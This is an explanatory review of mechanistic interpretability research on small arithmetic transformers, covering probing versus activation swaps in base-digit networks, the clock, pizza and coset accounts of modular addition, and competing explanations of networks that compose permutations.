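This looks like a program in four stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For position 1 of 255 in base 16, the stages give 16, about 15.94, 15, and 15. Another possible program would divide N by B repeatedly, keep the remainders (15 and 15 for 255), and use D only at the end, to pick the remainder at that position.

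Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers, with different random starting weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On pairs of number and base that were missing from training, the networks got 99.83% of answers right on average, and two of the three made no mistakes. The same numbers and bases had appeared in training in other pairs. The networks therefore hadn't just memorised the tested pairs, but we can't infer from this how they would do on numbers above 999.

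### What the probes found

The prompts in the main tests give N first, then B, then D, so the position holding D's value can draw on all three inputs. The network predicts the two figures of the answer from the two output positions that follow. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes at every position and layer and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

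At the D position, a probe predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 after layer 0 (the first of the ten) and N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96 after layer 2. The R² for the rounded-down quotient also reached 0.96. The final answer was most readable at an output position after the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. These results are roughly what one would expect if the network worked through the stages in order.

A linear formula predicting the same quantities directly from N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 for Bᴰ, 0.50 for the quotients and 0.33 for the answer, so these quantities are much easier to read from the activations than from the raw inputs. This was also true before training. When Darade and Thorat repeated the probing with the network's starting weights, the intermediate quantities were already substantially readable, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

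They measured the fraction of the possible improvement in R² that training achieved, (R² after − R² before) / (1 − R² before). This fraction was 98% for Bᴰ after layer 0 and 89% for the answer after layer 9. For the quotients at the D position, it was never more than about a third.

The high scores for the intermediate quantities are also less impressive than they look. With N = 999 and B = 16, the quotient is 999 at position 0, about 62 at position 1, about 4 at position 2 and less than 1 at position 3. Most of the quotient's variation comes from whether D is 0, in which case it equals N. Rounding changes the quotient by less than 1, so a probe can hardly distinguish the third stage from the second. Bᴰ took only a few dozen values because the probing data contained at most ten bases, and the same values appeared in the data for fitting and for scoring. A probe with 384 inputs could score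 well by learning each of those values separately.

Probes can also score well on untrained language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained models with 100 copies whose weights were randomly reset. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the reset copies. In another model, the initial word vectors alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45, and much of this accuracy remained after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers improved the predictions, but the improvement was clear only near the end of the network.

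### Blocking what the output positions read

In an attention layer, each position produces a query, compares it with the keys of earlier positions, and adds up those positions' values, weighted by how well each key matches. Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the D position at chosen layers and left all other attention unchanged.

Blocking layer 0 had no effect. Blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73%, and blocking all ten layers reduced it to 32%. That is roughly the accuracy of guessing the position, since most numbers in the task have three or four positions to ask about. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%, but blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%.

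The most important read happens at layer 1, which reads the state at the D position after layer 0. This is evidence against the idea that the output positions read the quotient only after layer 2, when its best version appears. The evidence is fairly weak, because probes could already read much of the quotient earlier.

### Swapping what the output positions read

Blocking a connection can put the network in an unnatural state, so Darade and Thorat next kept the connection and changed the information it carried. They ran the network on a donor prompt, saved the keys and values from the D position, and supplied them to the output positions during a run on the original prompt. They left everything else unchanged, including the original activations at the D position.

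With a donor that differed only in D, swapping at layer 1 alone made the network give the donor's answer in 68% of cases on average (43% to 81% across the three networks). A more informative experiment swapped at every layer and used three donors for each original prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for the digit at position 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15. The middle column of the table gives the answer we'd expect if the output positions took the quotient from the D position and then computed the remainder themselves, using the original base.

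| Donor prompt | Expected answer if the quotient is passed on | Result over all test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 | 06 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 09 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 00 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The output positions behave as if they get the value of D only from this connection. The second row is also evidence against Bᴰ, because changing the base changes Bᴰ whenever D is above 0. A 5-layer network gave almost identical results.

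The quotient at the D position is hardly part of how the base-digit networks compute the answer, even if they hold a second copy elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a causal test can miss one pathway when another is sufficient by itself. For that to have happened here, the second copy would have had to override the one at D every time, for every donor, so the copy at D would still have had no effect on the answer.

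### A circuit that keeps the inputs apart

The network might still combine the inputs somewhere in the prompt other than the D position, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. They started at the output positions, kept the connections whose removal hurt accuracy, and worked backwards from the positions those connections led to.

The resulting circuits kept about a fifth of the possible connections, counted layer by layer, and still got 93.4% of answers right. They were nearly the same in all three networks. The digits of N, the digits of B and the value of D all send information to the output positions, but stay mostly separate until then. The first output position also sends information to the second.

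Making the search stricter or looser hardly changed this. Only three of the 27 variations had any connection between the separate parts, and it always ran from the letter that marks N to the letter that marks B. In this prompt order the letter N comes before every digit, so it can't carry information about the number's value.

The circuit also supports the swap results, regardless of what the output positions read. It cuts the D position off from the digits of N and B, so that position can no longer contain the quotient, yet the network still works most of the time. A search like this shows only that the remaining connections are enough, and the loss of six percentage points means that others may also contribute.

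### What the output positions might still compute

The experiments show that the D position doesn't pass the quotient to the output positions, but the network may still use the four-stage algorithm. N, B and D all reach the output positions, which could compute Bᴰ and the quotient there, divide repeatedly and choose a remainder, or use some less obvious method. Darade and Thorat did not analyze this last part of the computation, and they say they haven't ruled out the formula. In their title, "computed" means "used to form the answer".

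One could test the formula by looking for a quotient within the output positions and swapping only that. Suppose the original prompt again asks for position 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor prompt asks for position 1 of 400 in base 10. The donor's quotient is 40 and its answer is 00. If the output positions hold the quotient separately from the base, putting 40 into the original run should give 40 mod 16, or 08. Copying would be hard to defend as an explanation for that result, because 08 is the answer to neither prompt.

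Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quotient at the D position may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that help the output positions may produce similar quantities elsewhere. This seems plausible, particularly because some of the quantities were readable before any training.

### Readable in one place and used in another

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy had found the same mismatch in language tasks several years earlier, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with that task, yet probes could still tell past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, as they could for networks trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word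 vectors the networks started with.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about a property from BERT by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it used, and repeating this until no linear probe could find the property. Deleting detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, except by about a percentage point when the word to be predicted was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property affected word prediction.

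A probe can also mix directions that affect the model's output with others that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into features, which are candidate directions found by a separate network. Only about 12% of the features that contributed most to the probe were also among those the model's true-or-false verdict was most sensitive to. Deleting 16 features from this overlap changed 13% of verdicts, compared with 6% for 16 features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Some difference was expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the overlap partly for its influence on the verdict. The 6% also shows that the features important only to the probe had some effect on verdicts.

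Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts shapes in an image. In its middle layers, they replaced the activations for a shape in a one-shape image with those for the same shape in a two-shape image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the total from such activations. In the final layers, probes read the total with over 90% accuracy, but the same swap did not change the answer.

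A quantity may be hard to read from a network's activations partly because of the probe used. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether probes could identify a digit from the question in language models' activations at the end of the prompt. Unless they were trained on thousands of questions, ordinary probes were right at most 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When Merin compared prompts that differed only in that digit, probes were right about 80% of the time or more in each of four models, averaged over layers. The activations did contain the digit, but differences between the questions made it hard for ordinary probes to detect.

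Merin also found a model that uses a value at one position in the prompt but not at another. Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model from Alibaba, completed sentences asking for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The sentence never names the country, so the model has to infer it from the city. At the last word of the prompt, a probe could identify the country with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire vector there had no effect up to layer 20. At the city's name, replacing only the part of the vector that encodes the country with the part for another country produced that other country's capital in 79% of cases.

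"The model uses the country" is therefore too vague to be a finding about its algorithm. A mediator in Mueller and colleagues' sense has a location, and we have to test it there. Researchers should name the position and layer and, as Hu and colleagues propose, predict what a swap there should change and what it should leave alone. A failed swap is informative only if a similar swap works when it should, as the swaps of D did in the base-digit networks. Otherwise, the swap may have failed because the intervention was too weak to detect anything.

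The carry in long multiplication comes close to meeting this standard in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026). Pretrained language models seem to do arithmetic largely with heuristics, but Satariyan and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. The best version got 89% of products right. At the space before the answer's thousands digit, its activations lay on a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. The researchers swapped these activations between problems whose digit products for that column had equal or nearly equal sums, so that almost only the carry differed. In 84% of cases, swapping them after the fifth of six layers made the model produce the digit implied by the other problem's carry.

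Even this doesn't show whether the state contains the carry alone or the carry already added to the column's sum. Both possibilities predict the same digit when the two problems have the same column sum. Satariyan and colleagues note that swapping the state between problems whose column sums end in different digits would distinguish the two possibilities.

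## Modular addition and its rival algorithms

In modular arithmetic, or clock arithmetic, counting starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. For a modulus p, a + b mod p lies between 0 and p − 1.

Darade and Thorat did not determine how the base-digit networks finally combine their inputs. For modular addition, researchers have traced the computation through to the output, but they disagree about whether different networks use different algorithms.

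These networks receive each number as a separate token, not as a quantity. Each token has its own learned vector, called an embedding, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. For every possible answer c, the network computes a score, called a logit, and it outputs the answer with the highest score.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The prompt consists of a, b and an equals sign, and the network answers at the equals sign. From its weights they worked out an algorithm that later papers call the clock:

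1. The embedding turns each number into an angle. At frequency k the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores it as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then go round the circle k times.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
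3. The output weights compare the result with each candidate c by computing cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock. The angles add up to 420°, but a full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine, so the algorithm never has to subtract 12.

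The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. If the circle held 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998. Adding a second frequency separates the correct answer from its neighbours. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so 2 still scores 1 but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The combined scores are 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the closest remaining rivals, 0 and 4.

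### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Unrelated vectors would have spread over all 56 frequencies.

The weights from the MLP to the scores were also simple. They consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the total size. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. This is the best evidence that the angle of the sum is an intermediate state.

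Ablations supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of five cos(w(a+b−c)) terms lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

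The improvements are weaker evidence than the damage from deleting the ten directions, because the network was already almost perfect and its loss was tiny both before and after the improvements. But these ablations mostly test the MLP's output, and they don't establish how the network got from two separate angles to the angle of the sum.

Sums of cosines are still the standard account. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) uses them to check networks trained with other learning rules, again by keeping or removing frequencies.

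### What happened during training

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every test pair wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two progress measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss measures the network's error with only the five key frequencies kept in its scores, so it falls as the clock begins to work. Excluded loss measures the error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing them should leave a memorised table mostly intact, because the table is spread over many frequencies. Excluded loss therefore rises when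 the network comes to depend on the clock.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The clock was therefore forming long before the network's answers on the test set improved. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that it removed the memorised table once the clock could produce the answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

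One limitation of such measures is that somebody has to analyse the finished network first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive them at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would come.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. These networks also memorised first, but their weights kept growing during the first of two stages of generalisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw the weights shrink while the clock formed. He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all of them, and the one that starts out large and well aligned between the neuron's input and output weights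 outgrows the others, so the network's final frequencies depend partly on chance.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention can do this, since it multiplies one vector by a weight that depends on another. To find out what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which could only add the two vectors together. Both models learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

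Zhong and colleagues found that Model A works with the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Its coordinates follow from the rules for adding two cosines or two sines:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies along half the summed angle, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. For 9 + 5 on the twelve-hour clock, it is at 210° and a distance of 0.5. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it is at 30° and a distance of 1. These two points lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every answer has its own line, and the area nearest to that line looks like two facing slices of pizza.

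To get from the line to the answer, the network must treat its two sides alike and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy for an MLP to build, since its neurons typically apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for a candidate c comes out as approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

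This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 9 + 3, the numbers are at 270° and 90°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The factor is cos 90° = 0, and every candidate answer scores zero. The same happens with 8 + 2 and 10 + 4, although the three sums have different answers.

Other frequencies can help, because two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not at another. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59. Model A mainly used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factors are 0.03, 0.93 and 0.13, so the model relies almost entirely on frequency 17. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in Model A's embeddings, the model got 32.8% of answers right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and Model B got every answer right.

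Extra circles of the same kind would not let the network solve 9 + 3 modulo 12, because the factor is zero at every odd frequency and even frequencies give 0 and 6 the same score. But for each circle, Model A had also learned a companion circle on which the numbers go round twice as fast. On such a circle 9 and 3 both land on 180°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. If the network reads this midpoint at the original frequency with the sign reversed, the candidate c scores cos(30°c), which is highest for the right answer, 0. With the companions included, Model A reached 100% accuracy, though they contributed little to most predictions.

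He and colleagues tested the central step in their own networks, which also add the two vectors, by replacing ReLU with other functions after training. The networks still got every answer right with the absolute value or the square, but accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³, which keep the sign of the input.

### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to a small change in the vector for a and to the same change in the vector for b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's vector depends on b's vector, so the responses generally differ. The measure was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

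The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores of correct answers. It divides their average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if the score depends almost entirely on the difference, as the pizza factor implies. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat 0.4 as the approximate border between the two algorithms. They also fitted both formulas to Model A's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

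They then trained many transformers that mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Among those with circular embeddings, mostly constant attention led to pizzas and mostly learned attention led to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become clocks, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may run a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

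Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. In the others, plots of the embeddings showed lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues suspected that these transformers used further algorithms.

### One approximate Chinese-remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one plan. (They also explain the looping curves: these appear when a plot pairs components that belong to two different frequencies.)

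The plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both sets. Mathematicians call such sets of evenly spaced numbers cosets.

A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no exact cosets of this kind, and McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets. Modulo 59, a wave of frequency 15 advances by 15/59 of a turn for each number, so four steps make 60/59 of a turn, which is almost exactly one full turn. A neuron with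 this frequency that responds strongly to a number therefore responds almost as strongly to the numbers four above and four below, and these numbers form an approximate coset.

On this account, each frequency gives high scores to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and adding the scores singles out the one number that scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues estimate that, for a modulus n, a network using about ln n randomly chosen frequencies would have an even chance of scoring the right answer well above every other candidate. For a modulus of 113, ln n is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies. In newly trained networks of three kinds, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli in the thousands.

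McCracken and colleagues also re-examined Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B. They held b at 5, varied a, and renumbered the inputs so that each neuron's wave completed one cycle. The neurons of the pizza, the clock and an ordinary MLP then looked alike. This result was almost inevitable, because with b fixed, a neuron that receives cos(w(a+b)) and one that receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) both trace a cosine wave as a varies. The two algorithms differ only when both numbers vary. A more informative finding is that in both models, the neurons of one frequency together raise the scores of an approximate coset.

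The strongest evidence comes from replacing the input to each first-layer neuron in their newly trained networks with the sum of a fitted wave in a and a fitted wave in b. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings, which would be surprising if attention had already multiplied the two inputs.

The comparison with remainders is looser. Modulo 66, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues count this as strong evidence for their account. Modulo 91, MLPs showed no such preference over 100,000 training runs. McCracken and colleagues count this as support too, because it suggests that networks treat exact and approximate cosets alike. If either result supports the account, the choice of frequencies is a weak test of it.

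### Whether the clock exists

Seven months after proposing the unified account, much of the same group made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at everything the MLP's neurons receive at one frequency. They model each neuron's input as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are shifts that vary from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal, this expands to

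(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ,

so the neurons receive only the two sums, which give the pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs of numbers, the midpoints fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons together receive both angles separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock that had finished adding the angles before the MLP would give a bare circle.

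Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in Zhong and colleagues' Model B, the original example of the clock algorithm. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close, as in Model A. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. Transformers with learned and constant attention were nearly alike, and only MLPs that received the two vectors side by side usually formed a torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

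This is good evidence that attention alone doesn't add the angles. But Nanda and colleagues had said that attention and the MLP add them jointly, which is compatible with a disc at the MLP's input. In their network, pure cos(w(a+b−c)) terms explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Those terms would have explained only about 81% if the scores had contained the full pizza factor, so this network's output was closer to a clock's than to a pizza's.

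The two kinds of transformer also differ in ways the disc doesn't capture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention, a few neurons receive a term that requires multiplying the inputs. When they applied Zhong and colleagues' measures to their own networks, the results for learned and constant attention overlapped, but they rate the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". A component that holds less than 1% of the variance may still affect the output, and researchers would have to remove it to find out.

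### How many algorithms there are

The networks fall into different groups depending on what one compares. The table covers Zhong and colleagues' two models and the MLPs that take the vectors side by side as input.

| What one compares | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) | MLP with vectors side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| How frequencies combine | Scores add up and agree on the answer | The same | The same |
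| What the MLP's neurons receive at one frequency | Disc | Disc | Torus |
| Score of the right answer as a and b move apart | Falls | Depends much less on the distance | Depends much less on the distance |

There is one algorithm by the first comparison and two by either the second or the third. The second groups the clock with the pizza, while the third groups it with the MLP that forms a torus.

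McCracken and colleagues choose the first comparison deliberately, because they define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network. They liken the clock and the pizza to two versions of breadth-first search that store their data differently. They place their account at Marr's computational level, but it seems to belong at least partly to his middle level, because it specifies intermediate steps as well as the function. Zhong and colleagues define an algorithm as what happens to a pair of vectors at one frequency, and each group's count of algorithms is correct under its own definition.

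If every waveform counts as a separate algorithm, there are many more than two algorithms for modular addition, and two papers from 2026 make this easier to see. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with independent shifts (the torus case) almost always adds correctly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves the same for idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture.

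The choice of coordinates can also make one algorithm look like another. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates, because the network runs the clock algorithm on the exponents. Nguyen cites the clock and the pizza as two algorithms and also accepts that the Chinese-remainder account unifies them. These claims are consistent if they refer to different levels of description.

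The accounts make different predictions, including about which wrong answers score highly. He and colleagues calculated that a network with the pizza factor, using every frequency and a squared activation, gives extra score to 2a and 2b when adding a and b. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the score peaks at the correct answer, 14, with false peaks half as high at 18 and 10. Nothing in the clock algorithm would raise the scores of 18 and 10 in particular.

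An interchange intervention would be more direct. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 4 and 9 + 5 both make 2. Suppose we take the MLP's input at one frequency during 10 + 4 and put it into the run on 9 + 5. If attention has already added the angles, the two inputs are the same and nothing changes. If the network is averaging vectors, the new input is at the centre of the clock, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, and that frequency stops contributing to the answer. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but a nearly opposite pair would work.

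The Chinese-remainder account is compatible with either result. It mainly predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, but only for networks that learn their embeddings or have more than one hidden layer. Simpler networks use far more frequencies (all 11 in He and colleagues' networks modulo 23), and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They also conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on other groups (clock arithmetic is the simplest example of a group).

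## Three explanations of networks that combine group elements

A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives the same result as a single operation in the collection. One operation must change nothing, and each operation must have one that undoes it. When three or more operations are done in sequence, the result must not depend on which adjacent pair is combined first. Clock arithmetic forms a group, and so do the shuffles of a few objects. The order of two shuffles often matters, unlike the order of two additions. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Reversing the order of the swaps gives ACB and then CAB.

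Three teams have analysed small networks that learned to combine shuffles of five objects. The input is a pair of shuffles, and the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as applying the pair in order. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learn the task almost perfectly, but each team explained them differently.

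### Representations and cosets

Suppose the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each of the six shuffles then leaves the triangle alone, turns it a third of the way round in either direction, or flips it about one of three axes. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. Such an assignment of matrices to group elements is called a representation. A second representation assigns 1 to even shuffles and −1 to odd ones, and a third assigns 1 to every shuffle. All three are irreducible, which means that they don't split into smaller representations, and the group has no other irreducible representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this group as its illustration.

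A coset here is a set of shuffles that share one fact, such as where A ends up. Two of the six shuffles leave A in first place: doing nothing, and swapping the last two places. Together they form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Doing either of them before another shuffle doesn't change where that shuffle puts A, so the subgroup sorts the six results into three cosets by A's position: ABC and ACB, BAC and CAB, BCA and CBA. Doing either of them afterwards doesn't change which object comes first, so the cosets then group the results by their first object.

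### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. For each representation ρ that it has learned, the steps are:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. The output weights score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c.

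If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the product is the matrix for "no movement", which has the largest trace. With the triangle's matrices, the correct answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two representations, the even-odd one and a "standard" one with 4 × 4 matrices, which is the five-object counterpart of the triangle. The embeddings could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the even-odd representation and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the directions for the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while deleting the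 directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly.

The second step is the weak point, because ReLU neurons add their inputs and it isn't obvious how a layer of them multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out explicitly only for the even-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Among the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance.

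### Counting shared cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. Before the ReLU, each neuron adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other. They found that these numbers take only a few values and are nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They checked 128 networks for shuffles of five objects and 100 for shuffles of six. Over 99% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and most showed it almost perfectly.

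With three objects, such a neuron could test whether A ends up in third place. The first shuffle puts A in some place, and the second fills third place with the object from some place. A ends up third only if these are the same place. Suppose places one, two and three have the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron takes the value of the place that the second shuffle draws from and subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle put A. If we swap the first two places and then the last two, both values are 0, so the result is 0 and A is third. In the other order, the first swap leaves A in place one and the second leaves third place unchanged, so the result is −1 − 1 = −2. The ReLU also turns −2 into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case.

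When either neuron fires, A is not in third place, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that puts it there. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such facts, which together identify the shuffle. In this account, the intermediate states are facts about cosets, and the network never forms the matrix ρ(ab).

Stander and colleagues argue that the scores look like traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that a candidate shares with the correct answer, and this count follows the trace. In the triangle example the match is exact. The trace is always one less than the number of objects that the candidate puts in the right place, so it is 3 − 1 for the correct answer, 1 − 1 for an answer that differs from it by a swap, and 0 − 1 for the other two. The same holds for the standard representation of five objects. The match between scores and traces, a large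 part of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence, is therefore what one would expect if the network counts cosets.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrices in the embeddings, except for the even-odd representation. They also found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81%, while those of neurons for different but equivalent subgroups, which often share a representation, had a correlation of about zero. So a list of the network's representations leaves out some of the differences between its neurons. This doesn't refute the matrix account, since different neurons could be working on different entries of the same matrix.

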